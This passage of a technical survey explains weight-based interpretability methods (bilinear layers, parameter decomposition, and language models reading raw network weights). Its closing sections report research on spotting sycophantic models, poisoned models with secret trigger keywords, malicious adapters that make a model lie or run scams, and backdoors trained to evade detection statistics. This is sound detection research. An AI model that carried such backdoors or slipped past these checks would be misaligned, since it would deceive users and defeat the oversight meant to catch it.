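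where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and *P* is the output matrix. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input, so the layer is still nonlinear, but every output is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. A table with three dimensions, called a third-order tensor, holds the weight of every pair of inputs for every output.

To find what drives an output feature, one combines the slices of the tensor according to the feature's direction. This gives a symmetric matrix *Q*, and the feature's value is *x*ᵀ*Qx*. An eigendecomposition rewrites that value as

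λ₁(*e*₁ · *x*)² + λ₂(*e*₂ · *x*)² + …

where the *e*ᵢ are input directions at right angles to one another and the λᵢ are their eigenvalues. No term mixes two of these directions, and the sum equals the original output exactly for every input.

For example, a unit that multiplies *x*₁ by *x*₂ computes AND for inputs of 0 and 1. Its matrix *Q* has the rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The eigenvalues are 0.5, for the direction (0.71, 0.71), and −0.5, for (0.71, −0.71):

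| Input | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either input alone activates both terms equally, so the terms cancel. A single bilinear unit can also compute XOR, as (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², which no single ReLU neuron can do.

Pearce and colleagues found the AND pattern in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its largest weights are for pairs that combine a negation feature with a feature that promotes negative words. Each of these features has almost no effect by itself. The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite, like the pair in the example. Those two terms alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's strength, or at 0.76 in cases where the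 feature was active. The researchers chose this circuit because it was clear, so it doesn't show how common such circuits are.

In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the leading directions looked like strokes. For the digit 5, two of them responded to the top horizontal stroke in slightly different positions. Networks trained from different random starts had similar leading directions, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of directions per digit hardly reduced accuracy. The researchers could also see overfitting in the weights, where some directions depended on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the network, they used these directions to design patterns that made it misread digits.

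The largest model studied had 16 layers. In this model and two smaller language models, two terms approximated most output features with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. However, the output features came from sparse autoencoders, so the method still needed data to find its nodes. The eigenvectors must also be at right angles to each other, unlike features in superposition, and each eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning.

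The method is also harder to use on deep models. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, notes that the number of eigenvectors traced back to the first layer grows exponentially with the number of layers. It also reports that further training can turn a language model with a standard nonlinearity into a bilinear one, with the loss expected of a model that was bilinear from the start. Existing models could therefore be converted, but later, larger efforts, such as Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, kept the ordinary MLP layers and approximated them.

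### Cost and scale

The approaches differ greatly in what they cost and how far researchers have taken them:

| Approach | Reported cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Bridges | A sparse model trained alongside the dense one | Four layers |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | Memory grows with the square of the dictionary size | Pythia-70M |
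| Sparse attention | About 14 days on eight H100 chips | OLMo-7B |
| Sparse factors | Under 1% of the data used for comparable transcoders | One matrix of Qwen3.5-27B; all attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small |
| Bilinear layers | About the same loss for equal training time | 16 layers |

The methods used on the largest models also change or explain the smallest share of them. Sparse attention leaves the MLP layers unchanged, and the result for the 27-billion-parameter model covers a single matrix. Weight-sparse training constrains nearly every weight in the model but takes by far the most compute.

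Much of that expense comes from hardware. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work. Zeros scattered through a matrix break up these blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they think weight-sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, which would rule out a fully interpretable frontier model of this kind.

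They propose two less ambitious uses. One is to train a series of sparse models, up to roughly the capability of GPT-3. The circuits in these models might recur in larger dense models. The other is to couple a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, so that there is much less to explain.

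## Splitting the weights themselves into components

Most of the methods so far look for features first and then calculate the weights between them. Parameter decomposition starts with the weights. It splits a network's parameters into components, each meant to hold one mechanism, and tries to identify which components the network needs for a given input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. If we write all the network's weights as one long vector, the fact could still correspond to a single direction in parameter space. Changing the weights along this direction would alter the output on inputs that use the fact and leave it unchanged on all others.

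The approach also avoids a weakness of transcoders, which may compute a layer's outputs differently from the layer itself. Parameter components add up to the original weights, so every combination of them is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

### Three requirements

The method of Braun and colleagues, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains components *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, each as large as the network's full list of parameters θ. It has three losses:

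1. Faithfulness here means that the components add up to the original parameters. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ and *P*₁ + *P*₂ + ….
2. Minimality means that the network needs few components for any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output and adds up only the *k* components with the largest effects. The loss is the difference between this reduced network's output and the original's.
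3. Simplicity means that each component involves few layers and few directions. For the components in use, the loss adds up |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of their matrices, with *p* between 0 and 1.

A matrix has as many nonzero singular values as its rank, so the third loss roughly measures rank. With *p* = 0.5, one singular value of 4 adds 2 to the loss, while two singular values of 2 add 2.83. Without the second and third losses, a single component containing the whole network would count as a perfect decomposition.

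In the pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, each column of the matrix *W* holds one feature's direction and matters only when that feature is active. The ideal components are therefore five matrices that each keep one column of *W* and have zeros elsewhere. APD's components matched these with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but their columns were about 11 per cent too short. A singular value decomposition could not have found the five components, because *W* has rank 2 and its decomposition has at most two terms.

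A second test network has 50 neurons and 100 inputs, and must calculate *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each input. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Removing half the components hardly changed the output as long as the components for the active inputs remained, but removing the components for active inputs caused large errors. Some components also partly represented a second function.

### Rank-one pieces and random ablation

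APD is impractical for larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the network itself, and researchers must choose *k* in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition. Subcomponents that the network always uses together form a larger component, which may span several layers.

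A subcomponent pairs a read direction *v* with a write direction *u*. It measures the activations *x* along *v* and writes the result along *u*, giving (*v* · *x*)*u*. For example, suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *u* = (2, 1). On the activations (3, 4), the reading is 5 and the subcomponent writes (10, 5). On (4, −3), the reading is 0, so removing the subcomponent would have no effect.

Putting the sum into the edge formula shows how this view relates to features and edges. For a source that writes along *d* and a target that reads along *r*, the edge is

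*r* · *Wd* = (*r* · *u*₁)(*v*₁ · *d*) + (*r* · *u*₂)(*v*₂ · *d*) + …

Each subcomponent therefore supplies part of the edge. Unlike a transcoder feature, it has no threshold between reading and writing, so the value it reads can be negative. It also belongs to a single matrix, so an MLP layer needs separate subcomponents for its input and output weights.

To decide which subcomponents an input needs, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) trains a second network to predict a causal importance *g* for each one, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the subcomponent by

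*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*ρ*

where *ρ* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If *g* is 0, the method may keep any fraction of it. Training penalizes changes in the network's output and adds a penalty on the sum of *g*ᵖ, because otherwise the second network could call everything important.

Random ablation discourages feature splitting. Suppose the method replaced one general subcomponent with ten specialized near-copies and marked only one of them as important on each input. The random masks would partly switch on the other nine, making the output too large. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey checked this by inserting a two-by-two identity matrix into the pentagon network. SPD could use 20 subcomponents for this matrix, but only two ended up with a noticeable size.

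The two methods gave different results for the network with 50 neurons. APD split its output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found a single component of rank 50 that the network uses on every input. The later paper attributes the earlier result to a poor choice of *k*, but SPD also split the matrix into about 100 pieces when its penalty on importance was too strong. In a real model, where the correct decomposition is unknown, such a mistake would be harder to notice.

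### Decomposing a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer trained to form an induction head, and to GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, about the sports Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods played. The GPT-2 experiment showed that using so little data is risky, because most of the model is idle on two sentences and training can write new computation into the unused components.

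In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its embedding and unembedding matrices. They had trained the model on ordinary text. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), modifies SPD's losses and adds two more.

The first new loss replaces random masks with the most damaging ones that an optimizer can find. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to a logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3, so both should count as important. Random sampling rarely produces the most damaging masks in a large model. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this search, they found decompositions in which some combination of supposedly harmless ablations made the predictions worse than random guessing.

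The evaluation makes the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch, as in the adversarial test suggested for weight-sparse circuits, so that it can't exploit random noise. Otherwise, if 50 unused subcomponents each added 0.01 to a logit and another 50 each subtracted 0.01, the adversary could keep only the first 50 and raise the logit by 0.5.

The second new loss separates mechanisms that share a subcomponent. A subcomponent that is important at *n* positions in the text adds roughly *n* log₂(1 + *n*) to the loss. One subcomponent important at eight positions adds 25.4, while two important at four positions each add 18.6 in total. The ordinary importance penalty is the same in both cases.

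The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. An average position needed 205 of them. The table shows the loss of the decomposed model, and how far through its own training the original model had the same loss:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
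| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

When the adversary searched for damaging masks, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps and 25.3 nats after 160. Some subcomponents classified as unimportant must therefore matter in combination.

VPD compared more favourably with transcoders. When the researchers raised the limit on subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, VPD kept using between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. The number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. VPD also needed fewer active units for a given loss than transcoders with their standard training, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

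### What the components did

VPD also decomposes attention, and its subcomponents usually span several heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are in use on almost every token and direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention, and removing others had little effect. Another pair connects the word "it" with forms of "to be". Bushnaq and colleagues do not call this spread across heads superposition, because superposition would require the layer to perform more computations than it has heads.

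After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59 per cent. The researchers traced two main paths. One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other detects the verb and promotes pronouns. Removing one output subcomponent from the first path changed the most likely next word to "his".

Six subcomponents from these paths were enough to raise the probability of "her" to 90 per cent, but it fell below 0.05 per cent when an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to restore. A graph that kept the probability at 44 per cent under attack needed 150 subcomponents. The six subcomponents are an incomplete explanation because they promote the right answer but don't suppress the paths that lead to other answers. Drori found the same problem in pruned weight-sparse models, and Bushnaq and colleagues think it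 affects much of the earlier research on circuits.

They also hand-edited a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiling face. They changed its write direction to promote the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. Because the subcomponent's reading on emoticons is negative, the new direction had to point away from "o" to promote it.

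For comparison, the researchers trained a small correction to the same matrix. With ten training examples, the correction disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers had deliberately chosen an easy case for editing, in which a few subcomponents were devoted almost entirely to emoticons. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an informal hackathon project on the same model, fine-tuning worked better through a single subcomponent labelled only as German than through a broader selection.

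Cao and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-8B, which include the largest models decomposed so far. They used up to 36,864 components, trained on 2 billion tokens, and aimed for an average of 32 in use. In a post also titled *Interpreting language model parameters*, the VPD researchers call their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the adversarial results suggest that scale is not the only obstacle.

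### One weight shared by two features

All these methods assume that a network's weights are a sum of parts, one for each mechanism. Olah, Turner and Conerly doubt this. In their example, a network must double each of two features but has only one dimension to store them in. It can represent the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so the stored value is *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If the two are never active together, a single weight of 2 doubles both:

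| Active feature | Stored value | After the weight of 2 | ReLU(2*h*) | ReLU(−2*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, at 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second, at 3 | −3 | −6 | 0 | 6 |

Now suppose each feature has its own component. The first component must double *x*₁ when the second is absent, so it must be 2. By the same argument, the second must be 2. The two components then add up to 4, but the actual weight is 2. The weight behaves more like the maximum of the two requirements than their sum.

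Parameter decomposition would treat doubling as a single mechanism that happens to serve two features, much as SPD found one shared component for the identity matrix in the pentagon network. Olah, Turner and Conerly consider this view but find it less natural when the features are not exact opposites. The weights are then only partly shared and have different values, as in their toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions.

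A similar pattern may occur in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one for strongly positive readings and the other for strongly negative ones. They treat this as a fault that the frequency loss should reduce. But in the doubling example, no loss could separate the two uses without breaking the rule that components add up to the original weights.

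Parameter decomposition doesn't remove interference either. Turner and colleagues point out that components in different layers still connect by virtual weights through the residual stream. With 10,000 subcomponents, there are tens of millions of such connections. Bushnaq and colleagues build attribution graphs for single prompts instead of reading every connection, so they have not yet explained the model for all inputs at once.

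### Dense circuits in toy models

The search for sparse components would be misguided if networks naturally compute densely. Small networks that perform more computations than they have neurons can help test this. The first of them, the network with 50 neurons, seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the network's residual stream slightly mixes the inputs, which has the same effect as changing the target from ReLU(*x*) to ReLU(*x*) + *Mx* for some matrix *M*. The network did better than ignoring half the functions only when *M* was present, and its advantage grew with the size of *M*. APD and SPD may have described this network's weights correctly, but it was a poor test of whether they can separate computations in superposition.

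In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing. The network still ignored half the functions when trained on squared error, but it probably did compute in superposition when trained on the fourth power of the error. The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. For example, one error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same total squared error, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.25 respectively. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the resulting solution as sparse, with each feature using its own small set of neurons.

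*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) found the opposite for a different task. The network has 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and must calculate the AND of each of the 4,950 input pairs with 1,000 neurons. The trained network connected every neuron to every input, whereas the construction by Hänni and colleagues described earlier connects each neuron to only a few. About three-quarters of the trained weights were roughly 0.1, and the rest were roughly −0.25.

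For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both inputs, B1 for the first only, B2 for the second only, and C for neither. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, their outputs are:

| Class | Neither input active | Only the first active | Only the second active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
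| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four times (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly AND. The third active input adds noise, but the output layer averages over many neurons in each class. The sparse design has fewer neurons to average over, because if each neuron connects to a tenth of the inputs, only about one in 100 connects to both members of a pair. Newgas argues that this is why training produces the dense circuit, which appeared even when there were enough neurons to give every pair its own. With ten or more active inputs, the network began to use cruder solutions. The output layer's weights were also unlimited, unlike in real networks.

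Weight-sparse training would rule out this circuit, but parameter decomposition could still divide its first layer. Each input has its own column of weights, and a column has no effect when its input is 0. The layer therefore splits into 100 rank-one pieces, with only three in use at a time. But knowing which three are in use doesn't explain how the network computes AND, because that depends on how the columns combine at the ReLUs of all 1,000 neurons.

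Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their method. Using few parameters on an input is only a proxy for performing a simple computation, and they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is. Their preliminary analysis suggests that subcomponents in the language model's MLP layers interact more simply than in the worst case, but they call this far from definitive.

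## Using language models to read and label weights

Even a small weight-sparse transformer has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, and the subcomponents of a decomposed language model have tens of millions of connections between them. People can't inspect them all, so researchers have started to give the work to language models. In one approach, researchers run experiments on a single weight and ask a language model to describe the results. In another, they give the model a network's raw weights and ask it what the network does.

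### Writing a rule for one weight

WeightLens uses weights to label features. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim label the weights themselves. They don't choose a task first, because a weight that belongs to one circuit may also do something else on other text. For a single nonzero weight in an MLP layer, their pipeline has four steps:

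1. It sets the weight to zero, runs the original and edited models on the same text, and measures how much their predictions differ at each token.
2. It collects the tokens that account for 90 per cent of the total difference, with up to eight tokens of context on either side.
3. It shows these examples to a language model, which writes short Python functions that return "true" wherever the weight should matter. There are 100 of these candidate rules for each weight.
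4. It scores every rule and keeps the best one.

To score a rule, the pipeline removes the weight everywhere and then restores it at some of the tokens. Let *L*₀ be the original model's loss and *L*₁ the loss without the weight. Restoring the weight only where the rule is true gives a loss of *L*ᵣ, and restoring it only where the rule is false gives *L*ₙ. The two measures are

recovery = 1 − (*L*ᵣ − *L*₀) ÷ (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

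inverse = 1 − (*L*ₙ − *L*₀) ÷ (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. A rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and must be at least 0.75 to pass. Its coverage, the share of tokens for which the rule is true, must not exceed 0.5.

In an invented example, a weight matters on the Python keywords "import" and "from". The model's loss is 2.3400 with the weight and 2.3410 without it:

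| Rule: the token is … | Coverage | *L*ᵣ | *L*ₙ | Recovery | Inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "import" or "from" | 2% | 2.3401 | 2.3409 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "import" | 1% | 2.3406 | 2.3404 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| anything except a bracket | 90% | 2.3400 | 2.3410 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The first rule passes, but the second is too narrow. The third has a perfect score but gives almost no information about the weight, so the coverage limit excludes it. The limit also prevents rules from scoring well by chance. A rule that is true for a random half of the tokens restores about half of the effect, so it scores only about 0.5.

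A real weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model has exactly the first rule, with a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of 0.

### How many weights have a reliable rule

A rule might fit only the text that inspired it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore divided each model's text into 12 slices, wrote the rules from the first, and tested them on the others. In the strictest test, a weight's average score over ten new slices must clear the pass mark and lie reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

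| Model | Same text | One new slice | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent, which does not match the strictest test.

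Almost all the apparent successes in the dense models disappeared on new text, as expected if their individual weights serve many features at once. Replacing the language model that writes the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points, but the four networks stayed in the same order. Weights with a large effect on the loss were easier to label, and about a quarter of such weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test.

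Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule. Some may have a clear role that a short function over nearby tokens can't express, such as responding to any phrase that refers to a person. One weight in the quotation circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. When the rules could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Allowing rules that also use tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83.

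### Knowing when a weight matters

These labels can reveal structure that a neuron's activations don't show. One neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to detect speech verbs such as "whispered". Of the 20 input weights with the strongest effects, six are positive and matter on speech verbs, while three are negative and matter mainly on verbs of thinking, such as "believed". The neuron therefore separates speech from thought partly by inhibition, although some of the 20 rules did not pass on their own.

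However, a rule describes when a weight matters without identifying the relation between the features it connects. A weight of 2 and a weight of −2 into the same neuron could matter on exactly the same tokens and receive the same rule. Their signs would distinguish them, but stating that X promotes Y also requires labels for the features at both ends. The test text came from the same distribution as the text used to write the rules, so the results don't show whether a rule holds on unusual inputs.

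### Giving a language model the raw weights

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that a general-purpose language model could read weights without any training for the task. They printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what each network did. They also had it repair networks and write new ones, and they call all three tasks weight-space programming.

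*WeightBench* (2026) points out that some of the experiments gave Astra only the weights, while others allowed code or limited feedback on the network's behaviour. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that some results rest on only three or four answers, but that the researchers released complete logs.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu trained new networks for the reading tests, fixed the grading rules in advance and made several attempts at most questions. The main reading results were:

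| Question | Size of network (original; replication) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which game does it play? | 17,253; 13,586 weights | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Which shape does it draw? | 23,824; 28,000 weights | 3 of 3 shapes | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Which heads are induction heads? | 7.2 million; 7.1 million weights | Exact in 3 of 3 models | Main head found in 15 of 15 attempts |
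| What language was it trained on? | The same models | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Which of two models is sycophantic? | 270 million parameters each | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

The two language models were given different networks and instructions, so the table doesn't rank them. In Kundu's study, Claude also correctly identified all ten untrained networks included as controls.

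### Games that are visible in the first layer

The game result depends heavily on the network's design. Each input to the original networks represents one kind of object, such as the player or an obstacle, on one square of a 10 by 10 board. The prompt named these kinds of object. The five kinds give 500 inputs, which connect to 32 neurons, so the first layer has 16,000 weights, or 93 per cent of the network.

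Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned these weights into a heatmap with three lines of code. In the heatmap for Breakout, the player's squares form a row along the bottom, and in the one for Pac-Man, the moving objects trace the maze. These shapes appear because an input that is never active receives no updates during training and keeps its small initial weights.

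In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute tested how far the reading goes beyond this layout. Astra and Claude each named the right game in all 12 attempts. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so their answers depended on the weights.

The researchers then trained networks on three new games. Astra reliably recovered the layout but missed most of the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but did not work out that the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. In a game where an asteroid falls towards a spaceship, it never identified the ship as the source of the hazards. In one of three attempts at the third game, however, it correctly inferred that the "up" and "down" actions fire shots, because those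 actions had strong weights even though the player never left the middle row.

Kundu's game networks have no such layout, because their inputs are the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory. Claude identified Pong, Freeway and Breakout in 14 of 15 attempts but never identified Ms. Pac-Man. It correctly found the bytes with the largest weights, including those for Ms. Pac-Man. It then relied on remembered lists of what each byte stores for Pong and Breakout, but remembered no list that matched the Ms. Pac-Man bytes.

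Language models read a network much more completely when it contained an explicit program. Astra had written a Breakout network in which only 815 of 20,486 weights were nonzero. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to translate it back into Python. Both models could analyze the weights with code but were told not to run the network. The Python programs they wrote each chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This network has a few units that switch fully on or off, whereas training usually spreads a computation over many weights.

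### Familiar datasets and remembered labels

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) asked how much of a language model's answer comes from the weights and how much from knowledge of common datasets. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters on five datasets and gave the classifiers' weights to Claude, which had no tools. The prompts named the input channels only as red, green and blue.

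Claude twice recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles. In the dataset's standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles. Ahmed moved the vehicle outputs to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing what the network could do. Claude found that these four outputs belonged together, which shows that it was reading the output layer, but it still named them according to the standard order. It identified the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse, and was wrong about all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted.

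When a dataset was less familiar, Claude often named a familiar one instead. It identified all three networks trained on photographs of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks. For a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, Claude answered "animal photos" with 70 per cent confidence. It correctly linked a green feature to one of that network's outputs, but labelled the output "frog" when it stood for trees.

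Claude was better at calculations on small parts of a network. For example, it correctly inferred that one network's training had stopped after about three updates. Some layers keep a running estimate of each channel's variance, which starts at 1 and normally retains nine-tenths of its old value at each update. If the true variance is close to zero, the estimate after three updates is about 0.9³ = 0.729.

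Kundu found that Claude made similar guesses about networks trained for simple control tasks. To hide which task a network had learned, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs until every network had eight inputs and four outputs. This happens to be the standard shape for a task called LunarLander, and Claude answered LunarLander in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu changed the shape, 21 of 28 answers named another benchmark with the new shape. The other seven answers mentioned the unused inputs and were all correct.

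Ahmed's results come mostly from single runs of one language model, and Ahmed says that they do not refute the original study. Knowledge of datasets was not the only influence on the answers, which differed for two networks of the same shape, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on handwritten characters. Claude wrote that it had examined the middle layers only sparsely, but Ahmed never asked it to calculate an output for a particular image. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) still describes it as unclear how well the original findings carry over to unfamiliar networks.

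### Finding induction heads without instructions

Kundu's test on small language models is better evidence of genuine analysis. The three models had learned to predict characters in Python code, English, or Japanese written in Latin letters. Each had four layers with six attention heads. Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding, so nothing showed which vector stood for which character. Claude could use Python to do calculations on the remaining weights but could not run any part of the model.

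Claude's task was to find the induction heads and the heads that attend to the previous token, with no suggested method. In all 15 attempts, it calculated each head's QK and OV matrices and measured how strongly the output of earlier heads affected the keys of later ones. This is the method of Elhage and colleagues, and Claude also used their term "K-composition", so it had probably learned the method from published work and recognised when to apply it. Takehi and colleagues had reported the same behaviour in Astra.

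Kundu checked the answers by running the complete models on random characters repeated twice. Claude had named the main induction head every time, and every head it named had a higher measured score than every head it left out. In the Python and English models, it also named weaker heads that fell below Kundu's threshold. It never found the Python model's strongest previous-token head, because it assumed such heads must be in the first layer.

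Claude answered "English" for all three models. Its calculations had shown that the Python model used about 75 to 100 directions for its characters, while the other two used 26 to 38, but it drew the wrong conclusion from this difference. Astra's six correct answers on the original models conflict with this result, but nobody has tested both language models on the same networks.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

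The two studies also conflict on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In each pair of models, one had learned to answer correctly and the other to repeat the user's suggestion. Astra could not distinguish the two using only their weights, but Claude could.

Kundu gave Claude the embedding and vocabulary, which let it calculate how strongly each head copied answer labels such as "A" or "B". Takehi and colleagues do not say whether Astra had the same information. Kundu's test also had only three pairs, and Claude named the same head in both attempts at each pair. If those attempts are not independent, random guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

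The locations Claude gave are less certain than its choice of model. With access to attention patterns, it named heads that attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. The heads it named from weights alone did not show this difference in any of the six attempts. They might still copy the suggestion more strongly, but Kundu did not test this by removing them.

Goworek and colleagues tested larger changes in behaviour. They trained language models with 190 million parameters, including some trained on poisoned text that made them produce gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra had to choose between a poisoned model and a clean one by reading the weights, without running code. It was right in all 10 attempts when the poisoned text was present throughout training. When the researchers added the text afterwards, Astra was right in 7 of 10, which is not clearly better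 than chance.

Astra never found the keyword. In the first case, it singled out the poisoned model because only that model had trained embeddings for some rarely used tokens, but it mistook those tokens for the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary.

A harder test used adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. Astra had to pick the malicious adapter from a pair. It succeeded in 23 of 32 attempts when the malicious adapter made the model lie or run scams all the time, but did no better than chance when a keyword had to trigger the bad behaviour.

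### Repairs that work in different ways

A successful repair doesn't prove that a language model has read the weights correctly. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra could test its edits on practice problems. It changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, mainly to remove one direction linked to the repetition, and Qwen's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

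*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this edit is equivalent to pushing the model's activations along a fixed direction. Astra built that direction from short texts with and without repetition, so the information didn't come from the weights alone.

Claude achieved a similar improvement, from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent, by changing only the output. It made the choice of the next token more random and adjusted the scores of "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The added randomness alone raised the result to about 21 per cent. Interventions at different points in the network can stop the repetition, so the two edits don't identify a single cause.

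### Training a model to read weights

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to read the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. Each row of a weight matrix becomes a vector that the fine-tuned model processes like a token, along with a label for the matrix it came from.

The researchers first trained the oracle to calculate a network's output from its weights. When it had to calculate a whole MLP layer at once, its accuracy stopped at 45 per cent, about what a simple classifier could reach using only the layer's input. The researchers then had the oracle perform one matrix multiplication at a time, in five passes, while ordinary code handled the nonlinear steps. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent on networks that the oracle had not seen. The difficulty was therefore in combining the steps, as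 Ahmed suspected for Claude, rather than in reading the numbers.

In the second experiment, the oracle trained on about 4,400 networks to answer questions such as whether a network had dead neurons. These networks had various harmless faults but no backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The researchers then tested the oracle on 100 new networks, half of which had backdoors.

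They report the results as AUROC, which is the probability that a random network with a backdoor receives a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. The oracle scored 0.93 on one standard type of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. On that mixture, the researchers compared it with a statistic designed to detect unusual attention weights:

| Type of backdoor | Oracle | Statistic |
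|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Trained to avoid detection by statistics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Weak backdoor | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.74 | 0.52 |

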